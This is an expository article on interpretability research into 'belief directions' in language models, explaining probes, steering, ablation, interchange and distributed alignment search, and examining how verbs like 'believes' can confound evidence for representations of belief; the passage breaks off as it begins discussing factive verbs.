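# Mental-state verbs, factive verbs and non-mental reports as confounds in language model representations of belief

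## Belief directions and how they are found

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. A good continuation of a story depends on what the characters believe as well as on the facts, because characters act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. Psychologists call the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states *theory of mind*. Researchers first tested language models for it by asking them questions about stories. More recently, they have looked inside the models and found *belief directions*, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers from which a simple classifier can recover what a character believes. Shifting those numbers can change the model's answers about the character.

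The name "belief direction" may be premature, because a classifier could succeed by detecting any of several properties of sentences about beliefs. Such a sentence contains a claim, usually includes a word such as "thinks" or "believes", and can be true even when the claim is false. "The sign says the shop is open" can also be true when the shop is closed, although a sign has no mind. The classifier's accuracy alone is not enough to determine which property it detects.

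### The parts of a belief report

"Anna believes the cup is blue" is a *belief report*, a sentence that attributes a belief to someone. Anna is the holder, "believes" is the verb, and the claim that the cup is blue is the *content*. The report can be true even when the content is false, because Anna can believe the cup is blue when it is red.

An experimenter can change one part of the sentence "Anna believes that the cup is blue" at a time. Replacing "blue" with "red" changes the content. Replacing "believes" with "thinks" changes very little of the meaning, but replacing it with "knows" also commits the speaker to the cup being blue. Removing the holder (Anna) and the verb leaves "The cup is blue", which presents the same content as a fact. A sentence's *frame* is the perspective under which it presents a claim, such as Anna's belief, reality or a painting of the cup. Most experiments on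 belief directions compare sentences that differ in one of these respects, and the results become hard to interpret when the sentences differ in two at once.

### Activations and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds something to it. This running vector is called the *residual stream*, and the numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Inside each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "blue" can reflect the word "believes" a few tokens before. The model uses the vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible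 next token.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes activations as its input. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations distinguish true statements from false ones. She runs the model on many statements, records the activation vector **h** for each, and labels each one 1 or 0. Then she fits a vector of weights **w** and a constant *b* in the formula

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

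The product **w** · **h** multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing **w** and *b* so that *p* is high for label 1 and low for label 0. The researcher judges the probe by its accuracy on statements left out of the fitting. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method to decoding brain scans, and describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B.

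The weights **w** have as many entries as **h**, so they define a *direction* in the space of possible activations. *p* rises when **h** moves along **w** and stays the same when **h** moves at right angles to it. A second method, which takes less computation because it needs no fitting, subtracts the average activation for label 0 from the average for label 1. Researchers use both methods to find belief directions.

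A probe can use any feature that correlates with its label. If every sentence labeled "belief" contains the word "believes", and no other sentence does, then detecting that word gives perfect accuracy. This is a *lexical confound*, and the usual safeguard, retraining the probe on shuffled labels, does not detect it. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) ran this check on their belief probes in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, and accuracy dropped to chance. This rules out probes flexible enough to fit any labels. But shuffling removes the label's correlation with the word as well as with the meaning, so the accuracy of a probe that only detected the word would also drop to chance.

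### Steering, ablation and interchange

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the output.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction **v** to the activation **h** while the model runs, giving **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. If **v** is related to a character's belief, steering should change the model's answers about that character. Careful experiments also steer with random directions of similar size, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt the model.

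*Ablation* removes a direction. For a **v** of length 1, **h** becomes **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**, which leaves nothing along **v** and everything else unchanged. Cruder versions, listed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), overwrite a whole component with zeros, average values or values from another input. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) removed a small group of directions that determine whether a model answers a question about an object's colour with the colour a character believes it to be or with its real colour. In the open model OLMo-2-7B, the share of correct answers about the character's belief fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing a random group of eight directions left the answers intact.

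*Interchange* copies activations from one run of a model into another. The technique is also called "interchange intervention" or "activation patching" (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the researcher stores the activations from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with one stored activation pasted in at the same layer and position. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the pasted activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Steele and colleagues apply the technique to beliefs. They give their model "Anna believes the cup is blue" and, at the moment of answering, replace its activation along a few directions with the activation from an item where the colour is red. The model then answers "red".

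Wording can also confound interchange, because the copied activations may carry anything that differs between the two inputs. When only the colour differs, a changed answer is easy to interpret. A swap between "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "In reality the cup is red" could carry over the holder, the verb, the frame and the colour together, so researchers need further controls to tell which of these changed the answer.

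### The false-belief task

A barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. In a *false-belief task*, the question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher, and the correct answer is oat milk. Psychologists use false beliefs because, if Noor's belief were true, someone could answer correctly just by reporting what is in the pitcher. In the companion version, Noor sees the swap, so the correct answer is almond milk.

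The story comes from BigToM, a collection of such items introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 generated the items by filling in story templates. A model gets credit for a false-belief answer only if it also gets the true-belief version right. Otherwise, a model that missed the swap would answer "oat milk" and get credit for understanding what Noor believes.

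According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the most capable current models match people on many tests of this sort, though small changes in format can still disrupt their performance. Studying activations requires access to a model's internals, so researchers mostly use open models, and most of the evidence comes from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. These results may not hold for much larger models.

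### The first belief directions

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on BigToM stories in two open models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They added a statement after each story, ran the model on the whole text, and recorded the output of every attention head at the final token. They labelled each statement as true or false from the perspective of the protagonist (Noor, for example), and separately from the perspective of an all-knowing reader, whom they call the oracle.

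| End of the story | Statement | True for Noor | True for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The milk pitcher contains almond milk. | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The milk pitcher contains oat milk. | no | no |
| Noor does not see the swap | The milk pitcher contains almond milk. | no | yes |
| Noor does not see the swap | The milk pitcher contains oat milk. | yes | no |

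Zhu and colleagues print an example in which the tag "Belief:" precedes the statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The statement has no belief holder and no mental-state verb, and the tag is the same under every label. Bortoletto and colleagues, who adopted the design, print one example without a mental-state verb and another that reads "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". Within either format, the presence of "believes" does not depend on whether the label is yes or no, so a probe for that word would score at chance.

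In Mistral-7B, a probe on the best single head predicted the oracle's label with 97.8% accuracy, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. For the protagonist's label, the best head reached 78.3%, where chance was 50%. Far more heads encoded the oracle's perspective than the protagonist's, and most heads did no better than chance on the protagonist's label. Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe to assign each statement to one of the four rows of the table. Its best head reached 79.0%, where chance was 25%.

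The score for Noor's label deserves more weight than the four-way score. To get Noor's label right, a head has to reflect whether the statement is true in combination with whether she saw the swap, because she believes the true statement if she saw it and the false one if she did not. Knowing what is in the pitcher doesn't help by itself, since Noor agrees with the oracle in exactly two of the four rows, and neither does detecting the word "not" at the end of the story. The modest 78.3% is therefore hard to explain by any one word. The four-way probe's task is easier than it seems. Each row is determined by whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, so a linear probe could sort all four rows using a head that carried these two facts separately, without any representation of Noor's belief.

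Zhu and colleagues picked the attention heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs along several directions while the model answered BigToM questions. The "joint" direction below comes from the four-way probe and points towards the case where the statement is true for the protagonist and false in reality. The figures are proportions of correct answers, and the last column gives the proportion of stories where the model got both versions right.

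| Model | Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | protagonist | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | joint | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | none | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | random | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | protagonist | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
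| DeepSeek-7B | joint | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The joint direction doubled Mistral's false-belief score, while random directions had almost no effect. The protagonist probe's direction, which most plausibly encodes Noor's belief, also had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle's perspective masked it. Another reading is that the joint direction encodes, to a large extent, "the character missed the event", because every example in its row follows an ending in which the character fails to see or notice something. Pushing a model in that direction would raise false-belief scores and lower true-belief scores, as happened in both models (though Zhu and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's loss to answers in an invalid format). In DeepSeek, the gain and loss nearly cancel, so the score for both versions rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. Mistral did better, scoring 0.58 in the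 last column. A model that always gave the character's original belief would score zero there, so Mistral's answers still depended on the story.

The joint direction also raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on ToMi, a benchmark with quite different stories, from 63.8% to 71.0%. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU barely changed (57.5% to 57.7%). The direction's effect is therefore not limited to BigToM's templates, nor is it a general improvement in test performance. However, ToMi's stories, like BigToM's, depend on whether a character was present to see a change, so the result does not show whether the direction represents what the character believes or only whether the character missed the event.

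Bortoletto and colleagues extended the probing to 12 models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes for the oracle's label reached 95% accuracy even on Pythia-70M, which is a hundredth the size of Mistral-7B and unlikely to understand much of the plot. Accuracy on the protagonist's label rose with model size, to around 80% in Llama-2-13B, but putting ten random tokens in front of the statement was enough to lower it. Their steering worked better than Zhu and colleagues' did. They averaged the difference in activations between stories with the right answer attached and the same stories with the wrong one, and added that vector to the residual stream. In Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised accuracy on both versions together from 47% to 91%. True-belief and false-belief scores both went up, which cannot result from simply pushing the model towards "the character missed it".

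An improvement in a model's answers does not show what the added vector contains. Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered the small model Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on BigToM belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. They also ran probes for 45 kinds of mental activity on the steered activations. The probe scores for perceiving and valuing emotions rose by more than two points, and the score for questioning fell. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional processing underlies the improvement. A more cautious conclusion is that a vector that improves answers about belief may also change a good deal else.

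### Content probes and frame probes

Zhu and colleagues use *content probes*, which predict from a model's activations what claim the text attributes to someone, or whether a claim is true from that person's perspective. An experimenter can vary the content while keeping the verb fixed, as in "Anna believes that the cup is blue" and "Anna believes that the cup is red." This removes the verb as a confound, but other words can still be confounds, as "does not see" is in the four-way probe.

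A *frame probe* detects whether the text presents a claim as a belief, as reality or in some other frame. Here the wording is much harder to hold constant, because the text has to signal the frame, usually with a word. Steele and colleagues trained such a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model, to distinguish belief clauses like "Anna believes the cup is blue" from reality clauses like "In reality the cup is red", using the activations at the colour word. The probe classified every clause correctly at every layer from 1 to 28. Perfect accuracy at such an early layer is somewhat suspicious, because a single layer of attention can carry information about "believes" forward to "blue". A detector for the verb or for the phrase "In reality" would have scored just as well. Steele and colleagues conclude only that information about the frame is present at the colour word.

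Stories like Noor's partly avoid this problem because her belief follows from what she saw, so no sentence has to state it. But the words for seeing and not seeing then correlate with the frame instead.

There are therefore three possible accounts of a belief direction, and different directions in the same model may fit different accounts. The account that claims the least is that the direction detects particular words. If so, it should respond to "believes" wherever the word appears, even in "Anna believes in hard work", which doesn't attribute a particular claim to Anna, and it should respond less reliably when "reckons" replaces "believes".

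The direction may instead mark any context other than reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compare belief with paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations, using sentences such as "In the painting, the cup is green." They take the idea from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, who treats all of these as one operation in which the speaker opens a partial context and places claims inside it. Such a direction would still respond if the verb changed, and it would respond about as strongly to a painting or an outdated photograph as to Anna's belief.

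Finally, the direction may represent belief itself. If so, it should respond to "thinks", "reckons" and a story that implies a belief without any such verb, and clearly less to a painting or sign that conveys the same claim.

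## Telling the verb apart from the content it introduces

Researchers have to exclude the possibility that a belief direction only detects words before the other two accounts are worth comparing, and for that they need an exact definition of a lexical confound. Suppose a researcher gives each training sentence *x* a label *z*(*x*), which is 1 if the sentence presents its claim as a belief and 0 if it presents the claim as reality. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the sentence contains a particular word, such as "believes", and 0 otherwise. The word is a lexical confound in this training set if *c*(*x*) = *z*(*x*) for every sentence. Accuracy on more sentences of the same kind then cannot distinguish a probe that computes *c* from one that computes *z*, but other sentences can. For "Anna reckons the cup is blue", *z* is 1 and *c* is 0. (A word that accompanies the label only most of the time causes a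 milder form of the problem, since it raises accuracy without guaranteeing it.)

### A worked example

In a toy model, the activation for a sentence is the sum of a content component, a verb component and an attitude component, each with its own coordinate, so **h** = (content, verb, attitude). The content component is +1 for blue and −1 for red. The verb component depends only on the phrase that introduces the claim, and is +2 for "believes" and −2 for "in reality". The attitude component represents believing itself and is always zero.

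| Sentence | Content | Verb | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna believes the cup is blue. | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Anna believes the cup is red. | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| In reality the cup is blue. | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| In reality the cup is red. | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The researcher builds a frame probe by subtracting the average of the reality sentences from the average of the belief sentences: (0, 2, 0) − (0, −2, 0) = (0, 4, 0). The probe's score is four times the verb component, and a score above zero counts as "belief". Both "believes" sentences score +8 and both "in reality" sentences score −8, so the probe is 100% accurate even though the model represents nothing about believing.

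Now she tries the probe on new verbs. Each verb has its own component, which may not resemble the one for "believes". Say the components are +1.5 for "thinks", +0.5 for "reckons", −0.5 for "is convinced" and −1.5 for "suspects". The scores are +6, +2, −2 and −6, so the probe detects two of the four belief reports.

A sentence can also convey a belief without a belief verb, as in "Anna saw the cup while it was blue and left before Ben repainted it." The verb component is 0 for this sentence and for a comparison sentence with no believer, such as "The cup was blue until Ben repainted it." Because both sentences score 0, the probe cannot distinguish them and gets half of such pairs right.

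Suppose a second model differs only in that its attitude component is +1 whenever a sentence conveys a belief. The same training sentences give the direction (0, 4, 1). With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the score is 4 × verb + attitude − 0.5.

| Test of the frame probe | Attitude component absent | Attitude component present |
|---|---|---|
| "believes" against "in reality" | 100% | 100% |
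| Belief reports with the four new verbs | 50% | 50% |
| Beliefs without a verb, against matched sentences | 50% | 100% |

The top row, the result papers usually report, is the same for both models. Only the sentences without a verb distinguish them. In the middle row, "is convinced" scores −1.5 in the second model, so the probe misses it even though the attitude component is there. Training on a single verb had made the probe weight the verb four times as heavily as the attitude. A probe's failure on new verbs therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of belief.

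### Removing the confound

In the worked example, holding the verb constant and changing only the content, as for a content probe, gives a difference of (2, 0, 0). This cancels both the verb and the attitude, and the resulting direction responds just as strongly to "In reality the cup is blue". The design therefore gives no information about the frame.

For a frame probe, she can vary the verb. If she had trained on the four new verbs, whose components average zero, against four reality phrases that also average zero, the direction would have been (0, 0, 1) in the model with the attitude component and (0, 0, 0) in the model without it. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which leaves room for a separate feature for every word, so a probe trained on four verbs may learn only a list of those verbs. She therefore has to test on verbs left out of training. Even then, success with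 close synonyms is modest evidence, because models tend to learn similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts. If every new verb had a component of +1.5, as "thinks" does, the probe would recognise all of them even without an attitude component.

A harder test leaves out the verb and requires the reader to infer the belief from a story. The experimenter can also balance the words for seeing and not seeing, for example by having every story include one character who sees an event and another who misses it.

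Researchers also use control labels, which come in two forms that are easy to confuse. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising words. They then defined

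selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

On the early language model ELMo, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored nearly the same on real tags (97.2%) but 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points.

The other form shuffles labels across examples, which cannot reveal a lexical confound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property being probed. In the worked example, the probe on the model without an attitude component gets 100% on real labels and would get about 50% on shuffled ones, which is the highest selectivity a two-way probe can have.

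Random labels for each word are more useful against a lexical confound. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses them because a probe relying only on word identity would fit random tags as well as real ones. Applied to belief, the method would put "believes" and "in fact" in one arbitrary class and "reckons" and "in reality" in another. If a probe learned those classes as easily as the real ones, it might have succeeded on the real ones by memorising a list of words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve such a task for every word it has already seen. High control accuracy therefore shows that word identity is available to the probe, but not whether the probe used it for the real labels.

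A more direct check is to give a classifier the text alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports probes that sort questions into six levels of difficulty with 90% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 73%, so the vocabulary was enough to achieve most of the probes' accuracy. Word counts can distinguish a clause with "believes" from one with "in reality" with 100% accuracy, which no probe can beat, so the comparison is informative only on items with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which classifies users' requests by the capabilities they call for, includes 220 such items. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B beat word counts on them by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on what they classified.

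A contrast in which both classes contain the same words is even better. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether conclusions followed from premises. Some of the false conclusions rearranged the words of the true one, for instance by swapping "application" and "module". A probe on the activations ranked the true conclusion above these false ones about 90% of the time, which a classifier that only counts words could not do.

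### Stories that leave the belief unstated

BigToM stories such as Noor's partly meet this standard, because her belief follows from what she saw. Bortoletto and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang as the basis for the shuffled-label check on their BigToM probes, but they did not assign each word a fixed random label, so the check doesn't measure how accurate a probe could be by memorising words.

They also tested smaller probes. A probe on Llama-2-70B can have 16,385 parameters, enough to fit chance patterns in the data, so they compressed the activations to the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions along which the activations vary most and retrained the probes. The probes kept most of their accuracy, which is good evidence against overfitting. But the presence of a common word can easily be one of the main ways activations vary, and compression would then preserve the confound.

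The tests with altered prompts are more revealing. None of the alterations changes what the protagonist believes at the end of the story.

| Alteration | Effect on accuracy for the protagonist's label (Llama-2) |
|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| An extra belief statement, taken from another story | Lower in every model |
| A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | No improvement, generally lower |
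| A sentence giving the protagonist's initial belief | Higher |

Accuracy hardly dropped for probes trained on the oracle's label, which is whether the statement is true in the story. Even the irrelevant extra statement only lowered it to around 95%. But this label may be easier to read from the surface of the text. In Noor's story, the statement about almond milk is true whether or not she sees the swap, so a probe could do well by learning which kind of milk the story mentions later.

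The improvement in the last row is harder to interpret. The sentence "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk" appears in the story whether or not she later sees the swap, so it alone doesn't determine the label. But it nearly repeats one of the statements under test. The probe's task may have become easier because the model could match the two sentences, without representing Noor's final belief any better.

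Bortoletto and colleagues decoded the oracle's label from the first layers, while accuracy on the protagonist's label was low there and rose in the middle layers. Detecting a nearby word would not require the middle layers, which suggests that the protagonist probes pick up something the model computes from the story.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced such a computation in larger models than most of this research covers, chiefly Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and at each drink's token it stores the marks of the matching character and container. When asked what Bob believes the bottle holds, the model uses the marks for Bob and the bottle to find the mark of the right drink, then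 uses that mark to retrieve the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further lookback retrieves information about the character who is seen.

One intervention copied the activation at the final token from a second story into the original. The second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used different drinks. When the activation came from layers 34 to 52, the model named the *other* drink in the original story, which was the correct answer for neither story. Beyond layer 56, it named the drink from the second story. So the model first carries a pointer to the answer and only later the answer itself. Every question contains the verb "believe", so differences in the verb cannot explain these results, but the experiments also cannot show that "believe" contributes anything. The same lookup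 from Bob and the bottle to a drink would work equally well for a question about what Bob poured.

### Distributed alignment search

To separate the attributed value from the frame, Steele, Wen and Han needed to find the directions that control an answer. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because a single neuron often represents several things at once.

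Geiger and colleagues give an example with two neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two inputs, and the first input is encoded along a direction that matches neither neuron. The output is "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives −0.34 and 0.94, and the input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. An interchange meant to change the first input from 0 to 1 could copy the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output is wrongly "false". If we instead rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88 and the output is correctly "true".

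DAS learns such directions from examples. For the colour of a believed cup, it works as follows.

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a token and a number of directions *k*. She starts with *k* random directions at right angles to one another, written as the rows of a matrix **R**.
2. She runs the model on a base item, "Anna believes the cup is blue", and on a donor item whose colour is red, and stores the activations **h** and **h**′.
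3. She replaces the part of **h** that lies along the *k* directions with the matching part of **h**′, which gives **h** + **R**ᵀ**R**(**h**′ − **h**).
4. The model continues from the edited activation, and she notes the probability it gives to "red".
5. An optimisation algorithm adjusts **R** to raise that probability over many pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. She tests the finished directions on items that played no part in the search, next to *k* random directions.

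A successful search still doesn't establish what the directions represent, as Geiger and colleagues' own work shows. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found 256 directions that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with every swap changing the answer as predicted. They then searched inside those directions and found that they split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Swapping these parts still gave the predicted answer 98% of the time. The directions that seemed to represent entailment therefore stored the identities of the two words.

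### The value slot

Steele and colleagues used contexts that give one object two colours, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The two sentences appear in random order. The text then ends with "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is", and the model has to supply the colour. They first tested which models could keep characters' perspectives apart, using a related task in which an observer sees only one of two people paint an object. Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed. Qwen2.5-3B looked competent, with 87% accuracy, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on who painted last. Three models of about 7 billion parameters passed regardless of the order. The interventions used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

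Steele and colleagues used DAS to find a small subspace, at the token carrying the value, that controls which colour the model gives when asked about Anna's belief. They then applied this subspace, unchanged, to the question about reality. They report the result as *cross-frame transfer*, where 1 means the subspace moves answers in the other frame as much as in its own and 0 means it does no better than random directions.

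| Model | Cross-frame transfer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |

A subspace fitted to belief answers thus controlled answers about reality almost as well, and vice versa. Steele and colleagues call it a *value slot* because it holds the attributed colour without determining whose colour it is. Transfer remained high (0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B) when they replaced colours with materials. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen it ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 over five layers, but that model answered the unedited questions accurately enough for the analysis on only one of five samples of items, compared with all five for the 14-billion-parameter version.

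The verb cannot explain this result, because the subspace also works on clauses that contain no verb of belief. But the result raises a problem for belief directions in general. An experimenter who compares "Anna believes the cup is blue" with "Anna believes the cup is red" may find a direction that predicts the content perfectly and changes the model's answers about Anna, but is not specific to belief. The direction (2, 0, 0) in the worked example is one such direction.

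Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the reader has to infer. In the inferred case, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Subspaces fitted to stated beliefs controlled answers about inferred beliefs, and vice versa, with transfer between 0.74 and 0.97 in the models without instruction training. The subspaces overlap only partly, with about three of their eight dimensions lining up. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was only 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs, but 0.89 in the opposite direction.

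Changing which painter Carol saw switched the model's answer about her belief to the other colour in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a clause about who saw whom changed none of the Qwen models' answers and 5% of Mistral's. The first edit only exchanges the painters' names, so the story contains the same words before and after. No single word can reveal the answer, and the model has to combine who painted which colour with whom Carol saw.

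A sceptic could still describe the computation without mentioning belief, as finding the person who comes after "sees" and reporting that person's colour. The same rule would work for a question about what Carol's camera recorded. The question about Carol also contains the word "thinks", even though the story has no such verb.

### The router

The value slot serves both frames, so something else must determine whether the model answers "blue" or "red". Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question. They used a second context about a different object in a different colour, which they call an anchor. For example, the anchor might report Ben's belief that a hat is green. They copied part of the anchor's activation into the last token of the plain question "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the real colour, red.

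The answer should become "green", the anchor's colour, if the copied part contained a colour, and "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if it selected a frame. The answer was the believed colour in every case. An anchor about reality had the opposite effect on questions about belief. This held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2, with 90 test items for each model. Steele and colleagues call the subspace responsible a *router*.

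Belief and reality had separate routers. In Mistral, each frame's router produced none of the other router's effect, and in OLMo-2 it produced at most 1%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the belief router produced 16% of the reality router's effect, and the reality router produced 1% of the belief router's. Before running Mistral and OLMo-2, Steele and colleagues had set the maximum acceptable overlap at 30%.

There are two general reasons to distrust a subspace found by search. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily complicated maps can match any network to any algorithm. Steele and colleagues allow only linear maps, which greatly reduces this freedom. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that swapping even a single direction can produce an illusion, so a linear search can also mislead.

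They then removed the routers during ordinary runs, with no donor involved. OLMo-2's belief answers collapsed, and its accuracy on reality fell from 100% to 2.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 60% to zero on belief and from 77% to 2% on reality. Removing random subspaces had little effect, so the models do use the router directions when they answer.

In one check, copying a belief anchor into a question that already concerned belief should have left the answer unchanged, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. In Mistral the result was about the same as for random directions. Steele and colleagues attribute the disruption in Qwen to the anchor producing slightly unusual activations. This doesn't undo the main result, but the copied activity evidently does more than make the question one about belief.

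### How much the wording could still explain

The frame probe classified every clause correctly in layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it is the weakest evidence here for a representation of belief. Each context contains both "believes" and "in reality", which makes the task a little harder than spotting a word anywhere in the text, but an attention head that favours nearby tokens could still solve it by attending to whichever phrase came last.

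The probe of Villuri and colleagues was close to chance through layer 4, improved through the middle of the network and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One would expect this profile from a property that takes several layers to compute, whereas perfect accuracy from layer 1 looks much more like word detection. The profile is only suggestive, because a signal that appears late could still depend on particular words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can remain sensitive to wording in middle layers where linear probes have become worse at identifying the word.

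The router is a more serious candidate, and Steele and colleagues did test it with different verbs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model they used for this test, a router trained with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", and the anchor's colour appeared in at most 1.4% of answers. They conclude that the router is more than a detector for one wording. That seems right, but a detector for the whole family of words would pass the test too, because all three expressions are ordinary ways of attributing a belief and probably have related vectors.

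Their results on nested beliefs count against the simplest kind of word detector. A question such as "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" uses the same verb as the ordinary question, so a router that responded only to "thinks" should work for both. In Qwen2.5-14B, the nested question had a separate router, and neither router reproduced any of the other's effect. But the nested question also differs in wording, with a second "thinks" and an extra name, and this result also comes from a single model.

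Nobody has removed the phrase that marks the frame from the router experiments. The questions contain "thinks" or "in fact", and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) finds that "thinks" by itself shifts the answers of models and people. The plain question "The cup is" avoids both phrases, but there the frame comes from an anchor that states a belief. The results that Steele and colleagues obtained would fit a router that carried the instruction "use the colour from the clause with a word like 'believes' in it". Copying that instruction into the plain question would produce the believed colour, removing it would ruin the answers about belief, and it would contain no colour of its own.

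The inferred beliefs cannot fill this gap, because Steele and colleagues used them to study the value slot, which doesn't distinguish belief from reality. They did not train a router on anchors that only imply a belief. Such an anchor might describe Ben seeing a green hat and leaving before someone dyed it. If a router trained on that anchor made the model answer with the colour Anna believes the cup is, a list of belief verbs could not explain the effect.

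The range of sentences is also narrow. The main experiments use three templates, short names and a handful of colours, although the worked examples that helped the untuned models to answer had different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items. In the companion study of paintings, films and other contexts, Steele and colleagues used four wordings for each context, including belief. Probes recovered the colour with 69% to 84% accuracy across the nine contexts, compared with 25% to 27% for shuffled labels. With one fixed wording for each context, accuracy was 89% to 95%. These probes predict which colour the context assigns to the object, so they show that the content can still be decoded when the wording changes, though less accurately. They don't test whether the signal for belief can be decoded under the same changes.

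## What changes when "believes" becomes "knows"

Replacing "believes" with "reckons" tests whether a direction depends on one word, because the two verbs mean nearly the same thing. "Knows" also attributes a mental state to Anna and fits the same sentence, "Anna knows that the cup is blue," but a speaker who uses it normally commits herself to the cup being blue. If a model's activations differ between the "believes" and "knows" versions, the difference may therefore concern the cup and have little to do with Anna's mind.

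### Factive and veridical verbs

A verb is *veridical* if an affirmative sentence containing it implies that the clause after the verb is true. "Anna proved that the money is missing" can be true only if the money is missing, but "Anna said that the money is missing" can be true even if it isn't, because Anna may have lied or made a mistake.

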